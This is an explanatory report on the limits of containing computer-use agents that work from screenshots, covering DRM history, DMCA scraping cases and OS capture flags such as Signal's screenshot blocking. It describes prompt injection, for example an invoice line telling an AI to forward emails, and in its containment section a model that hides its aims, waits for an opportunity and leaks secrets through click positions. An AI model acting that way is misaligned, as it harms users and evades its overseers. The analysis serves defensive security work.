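# Limits of containing agents that perceive and act through rendered pixels

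## How agents that work from screenshots see and act

A pixel-level agent is an AI system that operates a computer through the same interface a person uses, taking in screenshots and acting with mouse and keyboard events. It is one kind of computer-use agent. Other kinds may also read the code behind a web page, run commands in a terminal or call programs directly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example in which a user asks an agent on a smartphone to propose meeting dates by email, and the agent does so with simulated touches on the screen.

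Agents that work from screenshots are attractive because they can use many programs without a separate connection to each. Programs normally exchange data through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program offers to others, and a developer has to connect an AI system to each program individually. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) describes OpenAI's September 2026 model as working across browsers, spreadsheets, websites and desktop applications much as a person does. In their review of 87 agents, Sager and colleagues found the field shifting from text to images as the agent's input. They recommend the shift because screenshots have a more consistent structure across programs than the text behind an interface.

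The same generality creates a security problem. An agent that can use any program on the screen also sees whatever any program displays there, including content meant only for the user.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice through a banking app. The app draws its window, including the digits of the account number and the outline of the "Pay" button, into an area of memory. The app still holds the account number as characters, but it passes on only a picture of the window.

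The compositor is the part of an operating system that stacks the pictures from every open app in the right order, merges them into the final screen image and sends it to the display, often sixty times a second or more. While doing this, it has a record of which pixels came from which app, so it is a natural place to leave a window out of a screenshot. The merged image is a grid of colour values without that record, and nothing in it marks one region as a bank balance and another as a weather forecast.

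Next, a controlling program called the harness requests a screenshot, usually shrinks it, and sends it to the model. Most commercial models run on their developer's servers, so a copy of the screen leaves the machine over the internet before the agent takes its first action. The model is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes both images and text as input. It cuts the screenshot into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and processes those numbers along with the user's request and a record of earlier steps.

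The model outputs a short command, such as a click at certain coordinates or a string of characters to type. The harness converts the coordinates to those of the real screen and has the operating system produce the matching input event. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), a test of whether such agents can write software, did this with xdotool, a library that can generate any keyboard or mouse event. The banking app handles the click much as it would one from a physical mouse. It redraws its window, the harness takes another screenshot, and the next turn begins.

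Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, write the agent's side of this loop as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions:

π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ is what the agent observes at that step, g is the user's goal, c is the set of constraints, and hₜ is the agent's internal state, which it updates as it goes. hₜ is the important term for containment because an account number shown at step 3 can still influence a click at step 40, after the window has closed.

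Agents commonly take a screenshot every few seconds and miss what happens in between. Chen and colleagues point out that a short delay can turn a correct decision into a wrong action. If a dialogue box appears after the agent checks the screen, its click can land on the box instead of the intended target. They also distinguish the action that a model selects from the permission that the system exercises. A simple click can move money if it happens in a logged-in banking session.

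### Where the screenshot comes from

"Screenshot" covers several different operations, and a protection that works against one may have no effect on another.

Automation tools can request an image of a single tab from the browser's rendering engine. The image shows the page but not other windows or desktop notifications, and usually not the address bar. An agent that works only from these images sees only what the browser includes in them.

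A harness can instead request a screenshot of the whole desktop from the operating system. The agent then sees every visible window, including those unrelated to the task. But because the operating system supplies the image, it can first ask the user for permission, or leave out windows whose apps have set a capture flag, a setting that requests exclusion from screenshots.

Developers often run agents inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. The real computer can copy the simulated display without relying on the operating system inside the virtual machine.

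### Pixels and the accessibility tree

Besides using screenshots, an agent can perceive an interface through its accessibility tree, a structured description of what is on screen. Operating systems and browsers maintain this tree, originally for screen readers, which read interfaces aloud to blind users. In the tree, the "Pay" button is an entry with a role (button), a name ("Pay"), a state (enabled) and a position. An agent with access to the tree can select that entry directly instead of locating the button by its appearance.

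Aggarwal and Welleck divide existing agents into those that receive the tree or similar data and choose from a fixed menu of commands, and those that rely solely on screenshots and primitive mouse and keyboard actions. Some agents combine the two approaches. Because many models without special training handle raw coordinates badly, Aggarwal and Welleck gave their models a list of on-screen elements along with the screenshot, so that a model could name a button by its identifier.

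The screenshot and the accessibility tree can contain different information. Words inside a scanned document are visible in the pixels but may be missing from the tree, and a web page can carry a label for screen readers that doesn't appear on screen. An app that keeps a message out of screenshots has therefore not necessarily kept it from an agent that reads the tree. Blanking a window also doesn't stop an agent with file access from opening a file directly. Developers have a reason to give agents such access. When Aggarwal and Welleck added file editing and a command line to their screen-based agents, average accuracy on programming tasks rose from 22.9% to 50.7%. Newer models have exceeded those scores, but the incentive to give agents more than the screen remains.

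### How well the agents work

The most widely used test is OSWorld, a set of some 360 tasks on a real desktop system, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, the group behind the test repaired tasks that users had reported as faulty and reissued it as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the group's table of checked results up to 7 August 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, working from the screen alone with at most 100 steps per task. The best entry from July 2025 under the same restriction, the agent framework Agent S2.5 running on OpenAI's o3 model, scored 56.0%. Steel.dev, a site that tracks published benchmark results, listed a top score of 86.1% when it checked in October 2026. People score 72.4%, according to gentic.news.

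One system in Yutori's table does better, at 90.2%, but it also writes and runs code. Screenshots are now enough for this kind of work. Few entries use the accessibility tree, and none of those scores above 47.3%.

Differences of a few points between such scores mean little, because every score depends partly on the harness. Steel.dev notes that a run on a revised harness replaced Claude Mythos Preview's earlier result of 79.6%. R&D World (2026) lists the same model at 85.4%.

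Longer jobs remain harder. OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports the share of tasks that an agent completes in full, passing every checkpoint. *OSWorld2.0* reports that the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6%. By late November, Steel.dev listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%, with 77.9% of checkpoints reached, though Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading for that run. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 completed 32.0%. GPT-6 Astra reached 72.6% of checkpoints on the part of the test that needs no internet connection, taking roughly 40 minutes a task. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model gets through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed", Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's November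 release, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, again lists computer use among the improvements.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and scores agents on their progress through them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Typical errors across models included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal. Such errors limit what an agent can finish, but they are a poor way to protect secrets, because an agent that fails partway through a long workflow has still received every screen it passed through.

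### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places text or images where an agent will read them, so that the agent follows the outsider's instructions. This works because the model receives the user's request and the contents of the screen together, and has to infer which instructions it should obey. For example, an invoice might contain a line in small print telling any AI assistant to forward the last ten emails to a certain address. An agent may treat this line as part of its task, though a person would find it odd and ignore it. Chen and colleagues call software environments "mixed-trust by default" because one stream of observations can contain the user's wishes, harmless interface text and an attacker's message. The attacker doesn't need access to the computer and can get text onto its screen through an email or a product review.

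Models have become more resistant to prompt injection. In its June 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. In the card for the next model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described it as its most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection, where the attack arrives through content rather than from the user. Both results compare models with one another. They don't measure the worst that a successful attack could do, which a bank that gives an agent access to customer accounts would want to know.

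### What it means to contain such an agent

Containment means keeping information or an agent's effects within set limits, even when the agent or whoever is steering it would go past them. It covers three situations that need different defences.

A messaging app may hide its contents from its own user's assistant even if nobody suspects the assistant of anything. The app's maker may not want screenshots of private conversations to end up on another company's servers. The user can read the messages anyway and may want to allow this, so any barrier has to hold against the person who owns the machine.

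For an operator, such as a company that runs an agent over its customer records, the danger is an outsider who misleads the agent by prompt injection. The company controls the machine, and the agent has no aims that conflict with the company's. The company can't hide the records, because the agent has to read them to do its work, so the protection has to control what happens to the information afterwards.

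A developer testing a capable new model may have to suspect the model itself. It might pursue a goal nobody intended, behave well until it has an opportunity, and find ways to escape that no outsider suggested. Developers therefore use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. Controlling everything around the model gives them an advantage, but they must allow for tricks that an agent misled by an outsider is unlikely to try, such as encoding a secret in the exact position of a click.

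A defence can fail in one of these cases and work well in another. For example, a setting that the machine's owner can switch off is a weak barrier for the messaging app, but it may work well for the company, which owns the machine.

Film and music companies faced an older version of this problem, called the analog hole. People must receive content in usable form to watch or hear it, and they can then record it without its protection. An agent that works from screenshots must likewise receive the screen in usable form to work, which raises the question of whether software can still control where information goes after showing it to the agent.

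## The analog hole in film and music protection

The phrase "analog hole" came into use around 2000, as publishers began to sell films and music in digital formats with built-in copy protection. The general name for such protection is digital rights management (DRM). It usually involves encrypting a file and giving the key only to approved players. Encryption doesn't close the hole, because an approved player still has to decrypt the file to play it. The analog-hole argument has three steps:

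1. People can use information only after a device has rendered it, which means turning it into a picture or sound.
2. Anyone who receives the rendered version can record it.
3. The recording is free of the original controls.

Film and music companies spent some thirty years trying to close the analog hole. They tried to make recorders fail, and they hid marks in pictures and sound that would survive a recording. They also encrypted the cables and chips on the way to the screen, which left less of the path exposed. Every measure depended on the companies that made recorders, players or computers, and most failed where those companies did not cooperate.

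### Macrovision and the recorder law

Macrovision, which first appeared on commercial tapes in 1985, protected films on video cassette against people who copied rented tapes by connecting two recorders. A video recorder contains an automatic gain control, a circuit that measures the strength of the incoming signal and keeps the recording at a steady level. It measures this on lines of the video signal that never appear on screen, and Macrovision added strong pulses to those lines. The recorder then measured a signal much stronger than the real one and turned the level down. Because the pulses varied, the copy swung between dark and bright. The pulses didn't affect most televisions, so the original tape played normally.

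The scheme worked only if the second recorder had a gain control of the expected design. A recorder with a different circuit could make a clean copy, and at first manufacturers could legally sell such recorders.

Congress changed that in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which made it illegal to break many kinds of copy protection. One subsection, 17 USC 1201(k), required new VHS recorders to respond to the pulses by spoiling the copy, starting 18 months after the law passed. It let studios use the pulses to protect tapes, discs and pay-per-view films, but barred broadcasters from using them to stop viewers from recording ordinary television. The subsection also exempts any signal that a camcorder receives through its lens, so a camera that could record a protected film from a television screen remained legal.

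Most copiers didn't need the camera, because shops sold "stabilisers", small boxes that removed the pulses by replacing the off-screen lines with black. A hobbyist could build one from a cheap microcontroller and a few other parts. Macrovision sued one seller, Sima Products, and won a court order against selling the equipment before the two companies settled. The protection was weaker still on DVDs, because the disc carried only a few bits that made the player add the pulses, and copying programs ignored them. Macrovision probably did stop ordinary households that owned two recorders and no other equipment.

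### Watermarks in the sound

A watermark is a change to a picture or sound that people don't notice but a detector can find. It appeals to publishers because it can pass through the analog hole with the content. But it has no effect unless a device looks for it and stops when it finds it.

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of about 200 music and technology companies, planned to put detectors in portable music players. In September 2000 it invited the public to attack its candidate technologies, four of which were watermarks. For each watermark, contestants received a song without the mark, the same song with it, and a second song in marked form only. They had about three weeks to remove the mark from the second song without noticeably harming the sound. They had no detector to take apart and could test an attempt only by uploading it to an automated checker, which reported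 whether it had worked.

Scott Craver, Edward Felten and colleagues described their attacks in *Reading Between the Lines* (2001). They compared the marked and unmarked versions of the first song to see what each system had changed. One system added faint echoes, and the team found a very similar method by searching patents. Another removed narrow bands of frequencies, which the team filled back in. A third failed when they slightly stretched and squeezed the timing of the music. According to the checker's replies, they defeated all four systems.

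The contest was harder than a real attack would have been, because a detector in every music player would have given attackers millions of copies to study. Craver and colleagues concluded that no public watermark of this kind would stop copying. The recording industry warned that publishing could expose them to legal action under the DMCA, and they withdrew the paper from one conference before presenting it at another in August 2001. By then SDMI had suspended its work without agreeing on a technology.

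Studios put Cinavia, an audio watermark from Verance, in film soundtracks, and it survives even when somebody records the film in a cinema with a microphone. The Blu-ray licence required new players to include a detector from February 2012. If such a player finds the cinema mark in a film, it stops playback after some minutes. It can also mute an unencrypted copy of a retail disc, because the retail soundtrack carries a mark indicating that the disc should be encrypted.

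Cinavia therefore challenges the third step of the analog-hole argument, since the recording still carries a working control. But only licensed players contain the detector. The same file plays without interruption in VLC, a free media player whose developers never signed the licence. A watermark can identify a copy almost anywhere, while the power to stop playback extends only to companies that have agreed to use it. (A forensic watermark, which is different for each recipient, doesn't need the player's help because it serves to trace a leak afterwards.)

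### Encryption up to the screen

Digital video also needed protection on the cable, because a recorder could otherwise take a perfect copy from the player's output. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts the link between a player and a television. The two devices first agree on a secret number that an eavesdropper can't calculate.

The original version did this with a method from linear algebra. Each device has a public list *v* of 40 zeros and ones, with 20 of each, and a secret list *s* of 40 numbers. A licensing body calculates the secret list from a master table *M*, a 40-by-40 grid of 56-bit numbers that is symmetric about its diagonal:

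s = Mv (mod 2⁵⁶)

A player and a television swap their public lists, v₁ and v₂. The player then adds up those of its secret numbers whose positions hold a one in the television's list, and the television does the same with the player's list. Because *M* is symmetric, both arrive at the same total:

v₂ᵀMv₁ = v₁ᵀMv₂

This scheme is cheap to build into a chip, but all its calculations are linear. Scott Crosby, Ian Goldberg and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that an attacker who extracted the secret lists from about 40 devices could solve the equations and make valid keys for any device. The licensing body could normally blacklist a device whose keys had leaked, but that would not stop an attacker who could create new device identities at will.

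In September 2010 an unknown person published the HDCP master table, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Intel expected few people to use it, since an attacker would have to build hardware. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum built such hardware the following year with a reprogrammable circuit board that cost about 200 euros. Later versions of HDCP use standard public-key encryption, which the leaked table doesn't break. Even a perfect version would protect the picture only while it travels over the cable. The television has to decrypt the picture to show it, so a camera can still record it from the screen.

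Film companies also worried that a computer's owner could install a program that copied each frame after decryption. In response, Microsoft built the Protected Media Path into Windows Vista in 2007. Windows decoded the film in a protected process, a program whose memory other software could not normally read even with the owner's full privileges. It also checked that the relevant drivers carried approved signatures and that each active output had the encryption the film's licence required. If an output lacked that encryption, Windows lowered the resolution or switched the output off.

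The security researcher Peter Gutmann objected that the restrictions would burden every buyer with more complicated drivers and hardware that sometimes failed to work, even those who never played a protected film. Microsoft replied that the restrictions applied only when a film required them. In early 2007 another researcher, Alex Ionescu, reported a way to bypass protected processes but withheld the code, citing the DMCA.

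The protected path was about as close as DRM came to stopping a recording inside the computer. With it active, a screenshot typically shows a black rectangle where the film should be. Capture flags can have a similar effect for ordinary apps. The protected path had little effect on piracy because only one person had to decrypt the disc with software that ignored it, and everyone else could download the result.

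The Blu-ray licence, AACS (Advanced Access Content System), restricted analog outputs in stages. A studio could set a flag on a disc, the Image Constraint Token, that made players reduce the picture on analog connections to 960 by 540, a quarter of the full number of pixels. New players from 2011 on could send only standard-definition analog video from protected discs, and those from 2014 on could send none. Manufacturers complied because their players couldn't play the discs without a licence.

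The AACS restrictions on analog outputs hurt some early buyers of high-definition televisions, whose sets had no digital input. They did little to hinder pirates, because programmers had found ways to extract AACS keys by early 2007, which allowed digital copies better than anything an analog output could have provided. AACS restricted analog outputs as its licence specified, but by then piracy no longer depended much on them.

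### The attempt to close the hole by law

A licence binds only companies that need it, and a company can make devices that turn analog video into digital files without a film studio's permission. In 2005, US members of Congress James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers proposed the Digital Transition Content Security Act (H.R. 4569), which would have required such devices to detect and obey two signals together.

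The older of these, CGMS-A, is a short code in the off-screen lines that signals to a recorder how much copying the owner allows. It is easy to strip out. The other, VEIL, is a mark in the visible picture that is harder to remove. If a device detected VEIL but no CGMS-A, that would suggest somebody had removed the code, and the device could treat the video as forbidden to copy. Felten compared the combination to SDMI's watermarks.

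Felten also called the bill a "secret law", because anyone who wanted to read the VEIL detector's specification had to pay a private company $10,000 and promise not to discuss it. Gigi Sohn, the president of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, had raised a broader objection before a House committee that November. US copyright law allows some copying without permission, such as a short clip for criticism or teaching, but the DMCA makes it illegal to break encryption to get the clip. The analog hole still let people copy the clip without breaking encryption. A mandate would have closed it and required manufacturers to redesign DVD recorders and other legal products.

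The bill went to a subcommittee in 2006 and did not advance. Even if it had passed, existing converters would have stayed in use, as would any that people built or imported illegally. In 2009, the Motion Picture Association of America opposed a government exemption that would let teachers decrypt DVDs for class. It suggested that teachers use the analog hole instead, by filming the television with a camcorder.

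### One copy may be enough

Peter Biddle, Paul England, Marcus Peinado and Bryan Willman of Microsoft gave the best-known general account of why these measures fail in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002). By "darknet" they meant all the networks and habits by which people share copies, from discs passed between friends to file-sharing programs. They assumed that some fraction of users will have any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that users will copy a work if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link users.

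Suppose that each of *n* buyers has a small, independent chance *p* of producing an unprotected copy. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one buyer in 100,000 has the skill and inclination to defeat the protection, and a million people buy the film, the chance that at least one of them defeats it is more than 99.99%. On average, ten buyers would do so, and if their copies spread easily, the other 999,990 could download the film without defeating the protection themselves. Biddle and colleagues therefore expected even sophisticated DRM to be ineffective against a sufficiently efficient darknet. They added that strong protection could hurt sales by making the legal product less convenient than the pirated one, and advised publishers to compete on convenience and price.

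The usual reply is that a studio only needs enough people to pay, so protection can succeed without stopping every copy if it makes copying slow, unreliable or troublesome for most of them. Delaying copies also helps, because a film or game earns much of its money soon after release. In a 2024 study of 86 PC games with Denuvo, a commercial copy-protection product, William Volckmann estimated that a game lost about 20% of its revenue on average when crackers defeated the protection very early, and almost nothing if the protection lasted at least 12 weeks.

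Both sides can be right, because they disagree mainly about how efficient the sharing is and how long the content stays valuable. Biddle and colleagues themselves discussed obstacles to the darknet, including lawsuits against central file-sharing services and users who download without sharing anything. Three months of protection can be worth a great deal for a new game, but a person's medical diagnosis is just as private after three months as it was at the start.

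### When the viewer is an agent

A pixel-level agent receives the screen as a screenshot, which is already a recording, so the second step of the analog-hole argument is trivially true. Unlike a person, the agent doesn't need a camera or recording software and doesn't have to decide to record, and there is usually no conversion to an analog signal. The harness may shrink the image, but that hardly matters for text the agent has to be able to read. Once the agent has read a ten-digit account number, it can write the digits out again, and they amount to about 33 bits of information, compared with billions for a pirated film.

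Film companies could at least try to prevent recording without preventing watching. Windows can black out a protected film in screenshots while still showing it on the monitor. But an agent that works only from screenshots can't see anything missing from them. If Windows keeps an invoice out of the screenshots, for example, the agent can't pay it from the screen.

The third step is less certain. Someone who has filmed a television owns the tape and can give it to anybody. The agent's copy sits in the harness and in the model's working input, and it can leave only by the routes these systems have, such as typed text, clicks, files and messages to the user. A model in a sandbox with no route to the outside can hold a perfect copy of a secret but can't send it anywhere. Whether the copy is free of the original controls therefore depends on what the agent can send out and who receives it.

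For the maker of a private messaging app, the third step may already be true once the harness sends the first screenshot to the model's developer. A company that uses an agent in its customer database is in a better position, because it has decided to trust the developer with the images and worries mainly about prompt injection. It also controls more of the system than any film studio did. Cinavia failed whenever someone used an unlicensed player, but the company chooses the agent's harness, network and permissions, and can require controls in each.

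The darknet argument also changes when the content is a set of private records. Ten leaked copies of a film are as bad as a million, because they are all the same film. But if an agent handles a million customers, one in each run, and an attack succeeds in one run in 100,000, about ten customers lose their privacy. The failure is serious but limited, and halving the rate of successful attacks halves the damage.

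The calculation assumes that each run sees only one customer's record and that leaks are independent. A careless operator could easily break either condition. If every run can open the whole database, one leak can expose every customer, just as one leaked copy of a film can supply every viewer. One piece of malicious text that works on every copy of the agent can also expose everyone. Biddle and colleagues discussed a similar danger in DRM, where someone who breaks one player could write a program that breaks them all.

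Delaying a leak is less useful here than in the film business. Slowing an attacker down may help protect a card number, because a bank can cancel it within minutes of noticing the leak, but the bank can't cancel a customer's date of birth.

### Anti-circumvention law and software that reads pages

Where technical barriers have failed, companies have turned to the DMCA, and they now use it against software that reads web pages meant for people. Two current lawsuits concern SerpApi, which sends automated queries to Google and sells the results as data. Google sued in California. Reddit, whose discussions appear in Google's results, sued SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity, among others, in New York.

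Both cases concern SearchGuard, which Google launched in January 2025 to keep automated visitors out of its search results. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, SearchGuard sends the visitor's browser a challenge, a small program that requires the browser to return certain information about itself. A person's browser does this unnoticed, while large-scale automated systems typically fail. Google alleges that SerpApi disguises its queries as human ones and passes a solved challenge on to browsers that never completed it. The law provides damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. SerpApi calculates that even the minimum would total $7.06 trillion, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

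Section 1201(a) of the DMCA protects measures that control access to a copyrighted work, and these must operate with the copyright owner's authority. On 20 July 2026 Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's claims. Many search results contain no copyrighted material, and she held that for those results SearchGuard doesn't protect anything the DMCA covers. Google can't bring that part of the case again. Some results also include a panel with licensed images, but Google had not alleged facts showing that the images' owners had authorised SearchGuard to protect them.

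The judge rejected several of SerpApi's other arguments, finding that Google had adequately alleged circumvention and that a company can be liable for providing a circumvention service even if it doesn't sell the technology.

Southern (2026) reported in *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms* that Google filed a new complaint on 10 August, adding terms from its content licences. In a motion two weeks later, SerpApi (2026) argued that Google had still not plausibly alleged the owners' authority. The judge agreed on 9 November. Google had relied on its Reddit licence, arrangements with two unnamed companies and its own privacy policy, and Novaknown reports that the judge rejected all four. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the ruling doesn't make scraping lawful. The judge gave Google until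 30 November to amend the complaint again.

Reddit has done better than Google with a similar claim about the same system. Within weeks of the first Google ruling, the New York court let most of Reddit's DMCA case go ahead. According to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Reddit had described specific terms in its agreement with Google that restricted use of Reddit's content and required protection against unauthorised access. In its first complaint, Google had said little more than that it held licences.

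Mike Masnick, a longtime critic of such lawsuits, had objected that Reddit's users hold the copyright in their posts, and that SerpApi was copying from Google, not Reddit. He called the whole suit weird in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* (Masnick, 2026). The court answered that the DMCA lets "any person injured" sue, even without owning the copyright. Reddit had also written tens of thousands of posts and comments itself.

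SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard can't control access to text that any person may read. The court disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for the people who live in a house. On this view, a page that anyone can read can still be closed to software, and software that is disguised as a person may break the law by reading it.

That could matter for pixel-level agents, which operate browsers much as people do, but these cases don't settle the question. SerpApi is not such an agent, and it is accused of using false browser identities and sending enormous numbers of queries. An assistant that reads one page in its user's own browser, at the user's request, is doing something very different. Both courts also decided only whether the complaints described a valid claim, without testing the evidence. Reddit now also faces antitrust counterclaims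 over its deal with Google (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*).

Section 1201 would normally not protect an ordinary secret such as a bank balance or a customer's address, however strong the barrier in front of it, because copyright doesn't cover facts. Privacy law or a contract may apply instead.

Even for copyrighted text, the court dismissed the claim Reddit had also brought under section 1201(b), which covers tools that defeat restrictions on copying and other uses of a work. Loeb & Loeb report that the court did so because SearchGuard blocks access to content but doesn't control what anyone, including SerpApi, does with it afterwards. Ordinary copyright law still applies to the copies.

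## Blocking screen capture in the operating system

The maker of a messaging app can set a capture flag to request that the operating system leave the app's window out of screenshots, though the maker can't choose who looks at a user's screen. The compositor carries out the request.

### How a capture flag works

On Windows, an app sets the flag by calling SetWindowDisplayAffinity, which has existed since Windows 7. A messaging app could do this for a chat window, for example.

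1. The app gives Windows the window's identifier and a number for the kind of protection it wants. According to Microsoft's *SetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)*, a reference page for developers, the window must belong to the program that makes the call. One app therefore can't use the function to mark another's windows.
2. The app draws the chat as usual, and the compositor merges it into the image for the monitor. The user notices no difference.
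3. Another program, such as an agent's harness, requests a screenshot. The compositor prepares an image for that program, finds the flag on the chat window and leaves the contents out.
4. The harness sends this image to the model. However good the model's eyesight is, it can't recover the chat, because the pixels contain no trace of it.

The function accepts three values. WDA_NONE lifts any restriction. WDA_MONITOR shows the window's content only on the monitor; everywhere else the window appears without its content, typically as a black rectangle. WDA_EXCLUDEFROMCAPTURE removes the window from the capture altogether. Microsoft added this last value less for secrecy than to let apps keep things like their own recording buttons out of the captured picture without leaving a black patch, as its *new ways to do screen capture* (2019) explains.

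An agent that sees a black area can infer that a window is there. If Windows removes the chat window from the capture completely, the agent sees whatever lies behind it, such as a spreadsheet. The capture flag doesn't block input, so the chat window is still on the monitor and still receives clicks. An agent that aims for a cell in the spreadsheet may press the chat's "Call" button instead.

Microsoft warns developers that the flag, unlike a security feature or DRM, does not guarantee protection; someone could still photograph the screen, for example. On its developer blog, Microsoft promised only to make copying "a little more difficult". The flag works only while the compositor is running.

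### What each system offers

Android's equivalent is a window setting called FLAG_SECURE. It keeps a window out of screenshots and off any display that Android doesn't classify as secure. Developers have to set it for each window separately, including dialogue boxes. According to Google's documentation, they can also use it to keep a window's contents from the phone's assistant.

For most of its history, Apple's iOS had no general flag that apps could set to block screen capture. An app could detect a screenshot only after the user had taken it, but it could detect a recording in progress and cover its contents until the recording ended. iOS itself left the contents of password fields out of captures. iPhone apps can't see each other's windows except through recordings that the user starts, so the most important observers are Apple's own features.

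Mac programs can read much more of each other's windows. macOS has a window setting that was meant to prevent this, but the developers of the messaging app Signal have found no method that reliably blocks screenshots. According to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), they say macOS protects only against continuous recording. An agent usually takes one still image at a time, so this protection usually wouldn't stop it.

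| System | Ordinary apps that take screenshots | The system's own assistant | Accessibility services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, display affinity | Blocked | Recall, Microsoft's screenshot archive, leaves the window out | Tools that copy pixels may lose the window; the accessibility tree stays readable |
| Android, FLAG_SECURE | Blocked | Blocked, unless the system's maker grants an exemption | Screenshots blocked; the tree stays readable unless the app restricts it |
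| iOS 27, as Signal uses it | Already unable to see other apps, except in recordings the user starts | Siri's screenshots blocked, according to Signal | Apple's screen reader uses the tree, not screenshots |
| macOS | No reliable block on still images | No known flag; the user can exclude an app from Siri | Programs with the user's permission can read the tree |

The last column shows where blocking is weak on every system that lets third-party programs act as accessibility services, because a flag that blocks screen capture doesn't affect the accessibility tree.

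### Signal and Microsoft Recall

The messaging app Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt the messages. Any program that can copy the screen image while a message is displayed can get its text without breaking the encryption.

On 20 May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a program that takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the images in a searchable database so that the user can later find something that was on screen. Microsoft withdrew it after an outcry over security and brought it back a year later with changes. Writing for Signal, jlund (2025) argued in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* that the new version still put messages at risk. Signal responded by setting the Windows capture flag on its own window by default on Windows 11.

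jlund called this a DRM flag and joked that a villain had switched sides, since film companies had used the same kind of blocking against computer users. Microsoft had assured developers that flagged content "won't show up in Recall or any other screenshot application". That is firmer than the warning on its reference page. Microsoft can make the promise for Recall, because it writes Recall, but it has less control over what other people's software or cameras do.

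Signal used the flag because it had no better option. Recall's finer controls were mainly for browsers and users. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, Recall doesn't save private browsing in Edge, Chrome, Firefox or Opera. Users can also filter out specific apps and websites, such as a bank's, according to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*. Website filters have gaps, because parts of a filtered site can still appear in the browser's history or as embedded content on another page. And a filter protects a conversation only if the user knows to set it up. jlund wanted Microsoft to treat private messaging apps at least as well as it already treated private browsing windows.

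The capture flag was a crude substitute because it blocks every screenshot, including those the user wants. Someone who wants to keep a threatening message as evidence can't capture it until they turn the setting off. Signal made this easy, but added a warning and a request for confirmation so that people wouldn't do it by accident. On its help page, Signal advises people to switch off Recall or filter Signal out of it before turning the setting off.

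### Signal, Gemini and Siri

By late 2026, Google's assistant, Gemini, could order food and book rides by operating other companies' Android apps, according to *Signal now blocks Gemini and Siri AI from reading your messages* (Keverenge, 2026). Apple's Siri AI, introduced with iOS 27, can answer questions about whatever is on the screen.

*Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026) announced on 20 November 2026 that the app would block screenshots on phones too. Whittaker, Signal's president, called assistants that capture the screen "an existential threat to Signal". Users don't have to take Signal's privacy on trust, because outside experts can inspect its code and have tested its encryption for more than a decade. But when an assistant captures the screen, the messages go to whatever local database or remote server the assistant uses, where Signal can guarantee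 nothing. The other people in the conversation also lose their privacy, even if they never turned an assistant on.

TechSpot's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default* (2026) reports another reason, given by Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's head of strategy. Governments that want private messages could demand the data that agents have collected, without having to break encryption or plant malware on a phone.

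On iOS 27, Signal blocks screenshots by default, in the app and in the previews that appear when the user switches between apps. Users can turn off this setting, which is called Block Siri AI.

On Android, Signal turns on the block only when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Signal chose this narrower method because, on many manufacturers' versions of Android, it can't detect an attempted screenshot once screenshots are disabled, so it couldn't explain to the user why the attempt failed. When the block turns on, a prompt lets the user reverse it. According to Signal's source code, the prompt then doesn't reappear for 90 days.

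Signal can react to an assistant only if Android lets it detect the assistant, and Whittaker limited the promise to versions of Android where this is possible. A cautious user can avoid relying on detection by turning the same setting on permanently, but then can't take screenshots in Signal.

It is unclear how many messages these assistants had been capturing. Signal spent months on what Whittaker called forensic investigations of Android and iOS, because the companies had documented so little. Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents* (2026) notes that Signal hasn't published the findings, and reports finding no independent test of what Apple's or Google's agents store from Signal conversations. The features still had limited reach in November. Siri AI worked in six languages, Gemini's automatic screen reading worked only in English, and Apple didn't offer Siri AI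 on iPhones in the European Union or mainland China.

### What screenshot blocking leaves open

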